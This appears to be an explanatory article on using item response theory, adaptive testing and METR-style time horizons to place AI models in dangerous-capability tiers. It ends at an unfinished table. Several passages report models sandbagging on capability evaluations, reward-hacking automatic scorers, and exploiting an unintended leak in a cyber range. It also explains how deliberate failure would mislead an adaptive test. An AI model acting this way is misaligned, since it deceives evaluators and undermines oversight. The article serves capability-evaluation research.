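# Item response theory and adaptive testing for setting dangerous-capability tiers in AI models

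## Capability tiers and the statistics of test items

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that places test takers and test questions on a single scale. Examination boards have long used it to build and score tests such as the Graduate Record Examination. Evaluators of AI now use it to judge how far a new model's dangerous abilities reach when good test tasks are few and each one costs money. Adaptive testing, which grew out of the same theory, uses the scale to choose a model's next task based on its answers so far.

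### Tiers of dangerous capability

A tier is a range of dangerous capability that a developer or evaluator treats as one level, with its own test tasks and often its own safeguards. The idea entered company policy in September 2023, when the AI developer Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out "AI safety levels", which were modelled loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials and set stricter requirements at each higher capability threshold.

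For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The line between the tiers can also move without any change in the models. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026 to track the threat more closely, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

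OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them with no human help, or can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a goal. The framework requires safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical ones. OpenAI dropped the earlier "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in its operations. That was reasonable, but the framework now has no levels to distinguish between models below High.

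OpenAI's models reached both cyber levels within seven months. The company first treated a launch as High when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model Astra at Critical.

The framework defines both levels in words, not as test scores. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a level. An internal committee then weighs the results together with expert testing and other evidence. In terms of item response theory, the committee is looking for the cut score that matches each written definition, meaning the ability at which one tier ends and the next begins.

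### How a model passes over a tier

Ability may grow smoothly during training, but evaluators measure it only at intervals. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which contestants break into a system to recover a hidden string. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If an evaluator had set a tier between 40% and 60% to rehearse safeguards specific to that tier, neither model would have fallen within it.

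Such steps are harder to interpret when there are few tasks. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a model must penetrate emulated networks by chaining several exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists 15 of these scenarios, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, and GPT-5.3-Codex, one release later, passed 12. But all four models that OpenAI compared passed the same seven scenarios, and none passed two others, so only six scenarios distinguished between the models. An earlier model had passed one of those six, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it after OpenAI had patched an unintended vulnerability in the scenario, so the two models may not have faced the same task.

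Wide gaps in difficulty between test suites also make progress hard to measure. The security lab Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. An evaluator can learn from a zero only that the model's ability is somewhere below the difficulty of the tasks. Similarly, Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, shows only that its ability is somewhere above the difficulty of that test. If a model has nearly exhausted one suite and scores zero on another, its ability can rise a long way with little change in either score.

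Developers have responded by assigning the higher tier when the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, but the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber benchmarks, and OpenAI treated it as High because it could not rule the level out. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to Astra and the Critical level, and the company needed another 25 days of testing to settle the question. This approach is cautious, but it depends on tests that are good enough to raise the doubt, and a set with too few tasks or poorly spaced difficulties may not be.

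Developers have tried to forecast when their models will reach the next capability tier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card*, published in November 2025, rated the model below High in cybersecurity and predicted that models would cross that threshold in the near future. The prediction was correct but imprecise. Anthropic's first policy called for a more definite margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" meant to keep a growing model from overshooting a threshold before its next test. In its October 2024 revision of the policy, Anthropic conceded that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. The extra time presumably improved their work, but at a given pace of progress, it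 also lets models advance twice as far between evaluations.

### Three costs

More tasks at closer intervals would fix much of this, but they are expensive, and the expense has three parts that behave quite differently.

For TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions on laboratory errors, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out protocols they had used in person, add realistic mistakes and describe the failed result. Other experts reviewed the work. The finished set has 156 questions, three for each of 52 protocols. Tasks can also become less reliable as tests over time. Because models might have been trained on ExploitBench's contents, OpenAI built a new set for Astra from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities.

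Comparing a model's result with human performance also takes experts' time. Twelve experts with doctorates took TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. It recruited 19 experts for another set of protocol questions. OpenAI recorded scores for these baselines, but some evaluators also record working hours, and each timing of a two-day task takes two days of a specialist's time.

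Running the model comes last. Sixteen attempts at each of 15 scenarios make 240 runs per model, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns for a single attempt at one of its challenges.

An evaluator pays to build and time each task only once for as long as the task lasts, but pays to run it again for every new model. An adaptive test reduces the running cost by skipping tasks whose outcome is nearly certain. It doesn't reduce the cost of building tasks, and if anything it needs a larger pool to choose from. Any saving on expert-built tasks therefore has to be made in some other way, such as by finding out where one more task would add little.

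### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Evaluators usually report the percentage of tasks that a model passed. The figure depends on the tasks as much as on the model, and the tasks keep changing: OpenAI reworked its capture-the-flag set in July 2025 and enlarged its Cyber Range in three later system cards. Item response theory starts instead from the single item, which is anything scored in a test, from a multiple-choice question to a day-long task for an agent. Each item has a difficulty, b, and each model has an ability, θ (theta). The simplest statistical model in the family, the Rasch model, connects them in one formula for the probability of a pass:

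P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty enters the formula. When the two are equal, the exponential is 1 and the model passes half the time, which is also how the theory defines difficulty. Rearranged, the formula becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. Its unit is the logit. Each additional logit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

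| Gap between ability and difficulty (logits) | Odds of passing, ability higher | Pass rate, ability higher | Pass rate, ability lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 2% |

By this calculation, the rise in OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores from 27% to 76% is a gain of about 2.1 logits if all the challenges were equally hard. The challenges surely varied in difficulty, which makes the true gain larger, because the average pass rate across easy and hard items rises more slowly with ability than the pass rate on any one item.

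The formula can also quantify the problem with widely spaced tasks. Suppose an evaluator has five tasks at difficulty 0, five at difficulty 6, and a tier border at 3. One model has an ability of 2 and another an ability of 4. The most likely result for each model is to pass all five easy tasks and fail all five hard ones, with a probability of 48% in both cases. An evaluator who sees this result has no grounds for placing the model on either side of the border. If the next release has an ability of 8, it will pass about 88% of the hard tasks, and the recorded scores will appear to stay flat and then jump.

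Real items differ in sharpness as well as in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1, this is the Rasch formula again. A model one logit above an item's difficulty passes it 73% of the time if a is 1, 88% if a is 2, and only 62% if a is 0.5. When an item has low discrimination, the outcome depends heavily on luck, an ambiguous instruction or some unrelated skill. Extensions of the formula cover multiple-choice questions, which a weak model sometimes passes by guessing, and tasks that earn partial credit.

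### A scale without a zero

Analysts cannot observe θ or b directly, so they estimate both from a table of which models passed which items, choosing the values that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. This step, called calibration, does not produce a unique set of values. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and therefore every predicted pass rate. In the two-parameter model, doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged.

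The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Analysts choose them by convention, for example by setting the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, or, with the Rasch formula, by fixing every discrimination at 1. An ability of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and ratios such as "twice as able" are never meaningful, though differences on the same scale are. A cut score needs a separate argument that a model which passes items of a certain difficulty could do what the tier describes.

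Item response theory lets evaluators compare models that took different items. Suppose two models each pass half of their tasks. If one faced tasks of difficulty 1 and the other tasks of difficulty 3, their abilities are 1 and 3, and their pass rates match only because they were given different tasks. Under the Rasch formula, two models' log odds of success differ by θ₁ − θ₂ on any item, because the item's difficulty cancels in the subtraction. A hard test and an easy one should therefore give the same difference in ability between two models, apart from chance variation.

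Both sets of difficulties must be on the same scale, but separate calibrations each have their own zero. Linking them requires either some items that both groups of models took or some models that took both sets of items. If a developer replaces an entire test between releases and doesn't rerun any older model on the new one, there is no link between the two scales.

### Information and error

Some answers are worth more than others. A pass by a strong model on a trivial item changes nobody's estimate, while an answer to an item near the model's own level does. Fisher information puts a number on this. For one item under the two-parameter model it is

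I = a²P(1 − P)

The pass rate P changes with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), which is the signal, and a single pass-or-fail answer has variance P(1 − P), which is the noise. Squaring the signal and dividing by the noise gives the item's information, a²P(1 − P). For an item with a = 1, information peaks at 0.25 when P = 0.5. It falls to 0.105 when ability and difficulty are 2 logits apart, and to 0.018, about one fourteenth of the peak, when they are 4 logits apart. Doubling the discrimination, a, quadruples the information when ability equals the item's difficulty.

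Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE = 1 / √(total information)

Sixteen Rasch items pitched exactly at a model's ability give a total information of 4 and a standard error of half a logit. If the items were 4 logits too easy, it would take about 226 of them to reach the same standard error. Halving the error takes four times the information, so the number of items needed rises quickly with the precision required, and how many tasks a tier needs depends on how close a model is to its border. The seven Cyber Range scenarios that every model passed were of little use for telling the models apart, however much work went into them, because items that are far too easy provide little information.

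These formulas come from educational testing. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960, after work on children's reading tests. He valued it because its comparisons between people do not depend on which questions they answered. Frederic Lord, at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, had been developing a related theory since the early 1950s, using the cumulative form of the bell curve instead of the logistic curve. The statistician Allan Birnbaum contributed the two-parameter logistic model and much of the theory of information in his chapters of Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook. Lord later studied "tailored" tests, which adjust to the person taking them. These methods came into wide use only in the late 1970s and the 1980s, when computers became cheap.

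### The adaptive loop

An adaptive test needs an item bank, a stock of items that analysts have already calibrated. It then runs as a loop:

1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far, or from a starting guess if there are none.
2. Pick the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Run the model on the item and record a pass or a failure.
4. Update the estimate and its standard error.
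5. Stop if a stopping rule applies. Otherwise return to step 2.

For example, an adaptive test using a bank of Rasch items might start with a guess that the model's ability is 0, with a standard deviation of 2 logits. The most informative item then has difficulty 0. The model passes it, and the estimate, which combines the guess with the answer, rises to about 1.0. The next item therefore has difficulty 1. The model fails it, and the estimate falls to 0.3. The model then passes an item of difficulty 0.3, which raises the estimate to 0.8. After three answers, the uncertainty has dropped from 2 logits to about 1. Without a starting guess, a model that has passed every item, as Astra did on ExploitBench, has no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits its record better.

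The stopping rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To estimate ability precisely, the evaluator can end the test when the standard error falls below a chosen value. For a tier decision, the test can end sooner, as soon as the interval around the estimate no longer contains the cut score. A model far from the cut score needs only a few items, but one very near it could use up the whole item bank without settling the tier, so testers also set a maximum length.

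For human examinees, an adaptive test can typically be half as long as a fixed one and still be more precise. But its items must first be calibrated, and stable calibration takes hundreds of test-takers, sometimes a thousand. No evaluator of frontier AI has a thousand distinct models to test, let alone a thousand that can sometimes pass the hardest items. If every model fails an item, the data can't set an upper limit on its difficulty, and these are the items needed to test for the next tier.

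### One dimension, independent answers

The formulas rest on two assumptions, the first being that a single ability accounts for performance on all the items. If so, two models should come out in the same order on every set of tasks, apart from chance. The cyber results for GPT-5.3-Codex do not fully fit this prediction. It passed ten of the 11 Cyber Range scenarios with results for both models, while GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven. But in Irregular's tests, which OpenAI published in the same system card, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher on both simulated network attacks (100% against 86%) and vulnerability research (80% against 72%). Irregular ran the two models in different software, which may account for some of the reversal. Still, OpenAI distinguishes three skills behind severe cyberattacks (finding exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently), and a model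 could be strong in one and weak in another, in which case a single score would average over differences that matter to the tier decision.

The other assumption is local independence, which means that once the model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Test designers can easily violate this assumption. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each protocol, so a model that understands one protocol especially well has an advantage on all three. One Cyber Range scenario, Medium Command and Control, combines the contents of two others. In two different scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex also found and exploited a logging service that leaked secrets, until OpenAI closed the hole. This kind of overlap makes the summed information too high and the standard error too small. The ability estimate may still be about right, but the evaluator will trust it too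 much, and near a cut score that is enough to stop an adaptive test early.

Both assumptions concern recorded passes, but a model can fail for reasons other than inability. GPT-5.2 Thinking either refused to answer or deliberately limited its answer on 30% of the questions in one of OpenAI's biology sets, which lowered its score. OpenAI therefore counts such answers as successes when it decides on thresholds. Deliberate failure is harder to correct for. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception, reported that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose in questions about its capabilities in fields such as biology and chemistry. An adaptive test would follow each deliberate failure with an easier item, and its standard error would shrink as usual even though its ability estimate was too low.

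## METR's software tasks: difficulty measured by human working time

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the difficulty of a software task by the time a skilled human needs to finish it. Tasks that no model has passed are hard to calibrate from models' answers, but human working time gives a task a place on the scale before any model has tried it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the human working time of tasks that it completes at a stated rate, usually 50%.

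### How METR times its tasks

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from HCAST, RE-Bench and a new set of shorter software tasks called SWAA. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15, and revised another 53. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A short task may require finding a fact that anyone could look up in a few minutes, a longer one may require training a classifier, and the longest take a person up to about 30 hours. The tasks fall into 79 families of related work, and each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

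To time a task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and for these it uses an expert's estimate instead.

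These substitutes cluster at the hard end. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has measured human times for only five, presumably because of the cost. The scale therefore depends mostly on judgement in the range where an evaluator would want to place the next tier.

The measured times are also for people who are new to the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks its estimates, compares these people to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

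### From pass rates to a horizon

METR runs a model on the whole suite and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of passing a task and t is the time the task takes a human, in minutes. METR estimates α and β separately for each model. Because the logarithm is to base 2, every doubling of human time lowers the log odds of a pass by β. At a pass rate of 50%, the log odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

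A model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. It passes 92% of 16-minute tasks, 77% of 64-minute tasks and 23% of 17-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 52 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 76 seconds. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Measuring those would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could shift the result. Someone who wants to know when a model could do harm reliably may care about horizons at high success rates, but the data are much better for estimating horizons at lower rates.

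The curve is item response theory in a different notation. Taking β outside the bracket gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(α/β − log₂(t))

which is the two-parameter formula with ability θ = α/β, difficulty b = log₂(t) and discrimination a = β. A model's ability is then simply the logarithm of its horizon, and one unit of ability doubles the horizon. METR fixes every difficulty in advance from human times and estimates only the properties of the model.

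In the usual formula, each item has its own discrimination, but METR instead gives each model its own β. Two models' curves can then cross, with one model ahead on short tasks and the other on long ones, so no single number ranks them. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried a version with the same β for every model, which is the Rasch formula apart from the unit. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's original on 11 of 12 measures.

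Hours make a cut score easier to explain than logits do. Any new task with a human time can be placed on the scale without linking, provided that an hour of human work is as difficult for models in the new tasks as in the old. METR's results from enlarging its suite suggest that it may not be. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but METR thought it likely that the new tasks came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two suites can be compared because METR ran the same models on both, as in any other linking exercise.

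New testing software caused some of the change, though METR judged its effect small. On the same tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 minutes with the new. An ability estimate always applies to a model together with its tools and prompts.

### A flat stretch in the scale

METR's formula requires difficulty to rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on METR's data for 26 AI models and all 228 tasks. They fitted two statistical models of their own and compared them with Barry's shared-β version.

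The simpler one replaces log₂(t) with a function of it:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂(t))

The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that can bend or level off but never fall. All 26 models share the same f. METR had earlier tried splines and found no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model. A shared curve pools the evidence across models, and it can be read as converting human time into difficulty for AI.

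Their other statistical model goes a step further and allows two tasks with the same human time to differ in difficulty. It gives each task a latent difficulty, one that the analyst infers from results instead of reading it off a clock:

b = f(log₂(t)) + family effect + task effect

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βb

Both effects average zero, and their spread can vary with human time. A family effect raises or lowers the difficulty of all related tasks together, which accounts for one of the violations of local independence described earlier. The difficulty estimate for each task combines its human time with the results of every model that attempted it. With few models, this is a sensible compromise between relying entirely on human time and ignoring it. Nguyen and Fithian obtain a horizon by averaging the pass rate over the difficulties that a new task of each length might have, then finding the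 length at which the average is 50%.

They checked the fits by cross-validation. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. Keeping families whole prevents a curve from scoring well because it was fitted to near-copies of the test tasks. They used the log score and the Brier score (the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the result) to evaluate the whole curve, and two narrower scores to evaluate the horizons at 50% and 80%. They calculated each score with three ways of weighting tasks and families, and both new statistical models had better point estimates than the straight line on all 12 resulting measures.

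The improvement is uneven, however. Much of it comes from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis does little to revise the horizons of the models that safety teams now worry about. It is useful to those teams for what it found about the scale.

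f is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for a model than a 3-minute one, although it takes a person nearly seven times as long. Outside this range, f is close to the straight line that METR assumes. For six models with horizons in or near the flat range, the new horizon estimates differed substantially from METR's, and some fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

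The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. Random error in the human times would flatten the curve, but to flatten only this stretch, the error would have to be larger here than elsewhere, and Nguyen and Fithian took the times as given. The pattern also comes from a single suite, and a different set of 10-minute tasks might not show it.

### What uneven spacing does to tiers

Suppose an evaluator sets tier borders at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On Nguyen and Fithian's curve, the lower tier covers a much narrower range of difficulty than the upper one, even though the tiers look equally wide because each border is ten times the last. A modest gain in ability would therefore take a model through the whole lower tier.

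Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a fifth of a unit per doubling, and that the slope β is 0.6. A model that passes half of 3-minute tasks would then pass 40% of 30-minute tasks, while a model that passes half of 30-minute tasks would pass only 12% of 5-hour tasks. The first model is therefore much closer to the top of its tier than the second.

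Where f is flat, a horizon is also hard to estimate precisely. The horizon's error, in doublings, is roughly the error in the ability estimate divided by the slope of f. With a slope of one fifth of a unit per doubling, an error of half a unit in ability becomes 2.5 doublings, or a factor of almost six in time. Building more 10-minute tasks would make the ability estimate more precise but would not widen the tier, because the tasks would all have about the same difficulty. It is better to space the borders by estimated difficulty and use hours only to explain them.

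METR's published horizons suit this purpose better than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their latent-difficulty fit and compared them with METR's horizons for frontier models. The two agreed with an R² of 0.996, more closely than METR's horizons agreed with Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. This is because a model's ability depends on its results across the whole suite, so a local kink barely affects it. METR's figures are therefore good measures of ability labelled in minutes, and a rise from 3 to 30 on METR's chart represents about as much ability as a rise from 30 to 300. In the flat stretch, however, it is wrong to read "15 minutes" as meaning that the model passes half of all 15-minute tasks.

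The same problem could recur at longer durations, with worse consequences. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve need not stay straight beyond the longest existing tasks. If it flattened after 30 hours, a small gain in ability could take a model from two-day tasks to tasks of several weeks, and a tier between them would have little meaning. If it steepened, progress would appear to stall. Fitting a straight line to new data would hide either pattern, which is a good reason to re-estimate task difficulties whenever METR adds longer tasks.

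The overall relation between human working time and model success is strong for software tasks, but it does not hold equally well for every kind of work. METR found that human time correlated poorly with success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Evaluators who use METR's times to anchor other benchmarks, as the BRIDGE project does, need the relation to hold on those benchmarks too.

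### Six runs of the same task

METR runs each model six times on every task, for a total of about 1,000 runs. The repeats yield less information than one would expect from their number. In theory the runs take a day, but with repairs and checks an evaluation lasts at least one to two weeks.

GPT-5, for example, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which was close to its horizon at the time. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been an independent toss of a fair coin, six runs would have all had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. So a 50% horizon mostly means that the model can do some tasks of that length and cannot do others, rather than that it has an even chance on each one.

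Nguyen and Fithian found the same across the data. The straight-line fit with independent runs predicts that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Part of the excess arises because some tasks are easier or harder than expected from their human times. The rest comes from how well a particular model suits a particular task, since a model may know one software library well but not another. Nguyen and Fithian represent this remainder with a correlation, ρ, between repeated runs after accounting for ability and difficulty, and estimate a single value for all 26 models. In the fit, ρ reduces the weight of any model-task pair with many runs.

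A standard formula gives the number of independent runs that n correlated ones are worth:

effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If repeated runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, six runs provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones. An evaluator who ran 20 tasks six times each would have 120 results but the equivalent of only 34 independent ones, and would understate the standard error by nearly half if she treated them all as independent. Repeated runs do establish whether a model can do a particular task, which may be what an evaluator wants to know about a dangerous one. An additional task helps more than an additional run to locate the model on the scale, but it costs far more to build.

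### The end of the scale

Even with human times, METR needs tasks that a model fails, and two successive Anthropic models show how quickly those can run out.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the original suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, gave a horizon of 289 minutes, with a 95% interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. After METR raised the number of these long tasks to 31, the estimate became 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval's width fell from 3.5 doublings of human time to 2.1. The square-root rule for standard errors, applied to the long tasks alone, would have predicted a width of about 2.4 doublings, so the interval narrowed at least as much as expected.

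Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, slightly more than the interval for Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 was measured on a smaller suite with 17 fewer long tasks. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR could no longer set a firm upper limit on its ability.

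Such an interval is too wide for most tier decisions. A border at 8, 16 or 40 hours would lie inside it, and the model could belong on either side. METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and at that rate the interval spans almost 11 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and their human working times are more often guesses.

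On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A tier border set above 16 hours would therefore have been beyond the range those tasks could reliably measure.

Errors in the human times add to this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If METR's timings were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could really be 5 or 28 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less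 than 10% in every variation.

An error of this kind that is common to all tasks shifts all models together, without changing their order or spacing. It therefore matters a great deal for a tier that begins at a fixed number of hours, but hardly at all for one that begins, for example, one doubling above an existing model. ErnestScribbler also identified a possible bias but could not test for it with the public data. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and the error would grow towards the top of the scale.

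### When a model cheats

Models sometimes pass an automatic scorer's check without doing the task, which evaluators call a reward hack. METR looks for these runs using language models, keyword searches and manual inspection, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide the final scores. METR also fixes or drops tasks that are prone to reward hacking, which was one reason it removed and revised tasks in January.

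The choice of score has a large effect near the top of the suite. Suppose that a model makes 60 runs at 16-hour tasks. It passes 24 honestly, fails 24 and cheats on 12. With β fixed at 0.6, the horizon depends on what the evaluator does with those 12 runs:

| Score for the cheating runs | Pass rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 24 of 60 (40%) | 10 hours |
| No score (runs dropped) | 24 of 48 (50%) | 16 hours |
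| Pass | 36 of 60 (60%) | 26 hours |

If a tier border were set at 12 hours, the choice of scoring rule alone would determine the tier. The three values are defined differently, so more runs would not make them agree. The gap between them grows as β gets smaller, because on a shallower curve the same change in pass rate corresponds to a larger change in time.

Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model could have done. Scoring the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which avoids overstating its skill but may understate its danger. Dropping them assumes that cheating is unrelated to difficulty, which is doubtful if models cheat more when they are stuck. Scoring them as passes mixes the skill the task was meant to measure with skill at exploiting the test. These skills overlap in cybersecurity. When GPT-5.3-Codex exploited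 a leaking logging service in OpenAI's Cyber Range, it used an ability an attacker would want. For a tier decision, an evaluator would do best to publish the horizon under all three rules and, at least until someone has examined the cheating runs, to treat the model as above the border if the highest value is.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update on AI abilities that could speed up AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The additions extend the range of difficulty the suite can measure,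 but the human times for the very long tasks are estimates, so the weakness at the top of the earlier suite remains, now at longer task lengths.

In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers found none useful, so if usefulness had been the pass mark, every model would have scored zero and the scores would have shown no progress. But METR also rated the work against a bar, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Graded judgements can thus show progress within a tier that a pass-or-fail score would miss, though unlike automatic scoring, they require expert time for every new model.

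Software horizons may also be a poor guide to this kind of work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported the same week that its models did worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the more easily verified tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what the gap means. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

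## BRIDGE: tasks from different benchmarks on one scale

METR's scale depends on paying skilled people to do its tasks, and each new benchmark needs a new round of timing. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict human times without new human studies. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from five benchmarks using only the record of which models passed which tasks. It then compares estimated difficulty with human time on METR's 170 original tasks, and uses that relation to predict times for tasks in the other four benchmarks. If the method works, an evaluator can put hacking challenges, bug fixes and office work on one scale, labelled in hours, by running models instead of timing experts, though the tasks still cost as much to build.

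### How shared models link two sets of tasks

Suppose an evaluator calibrates a set of software tasks and a set of hacking challenges separately. Model X has an ability of 1 on the software scale and −1 on the hacking scale, and model Y has abilities of 3 and 1. Both models are two units lower on the hacking scale, so the evaluator adds 2 to every ability and difficulty on that scale to align it with the software scale. A hacking challenge of difficulty 0.5 moves to 2.5, and the evaluator can now compare it with any software task, even though the two sets share no items. If X and Y had been four units apart on the hacking scale instead of two, the evaluator would first have had to halve every value on that scale.

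The result depends on the assumption that X and Y each have the same ability in both fields. If both are better at hacking than their software results suggest, every hacking challenge will look easier than it is. Using more models helps average out these differences. If models' relative skill in the two fields varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the standard error is 0.5 units for a link through one model and 0.2 units for a link through six.

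Liu and colleagues link all five benchmarks at once. They put the results into one table, with a row for each model and a column for each task, and fit the two-parameter formula to the cells that have a result, which are about 51% of the total.

That figure makes the links look stronger than they are. More than 100 rows belong to coding agents (models combined with software that lets them edit and run code) from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. These agents fill more than 50,000 cells but have no results on the other benchmarks. METR's tasks have results from only 14 models, or at most 2,380 cells. Six of the 14 also attempted SWE-bench Verified, and one, GPT-4o, attempted the hacking benchmark Cybench. None attempted the other two benchmarks, MLE-bench and GDPval, so their tasks are placed on METR's scale indirectly.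 Some models link them to SWE-bench Verified, and the six models that attempted both SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks link those two. Errors accumulate across these links, and adding more coding agents to the table would not reduce the error in the weakest one.

### Turning every format into pass or fail

The two-parameter formula requires a pass or a failure in each cell, so Liu and colleagues had to choose a pass mark for every format.

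| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as a pass | Models shared with METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
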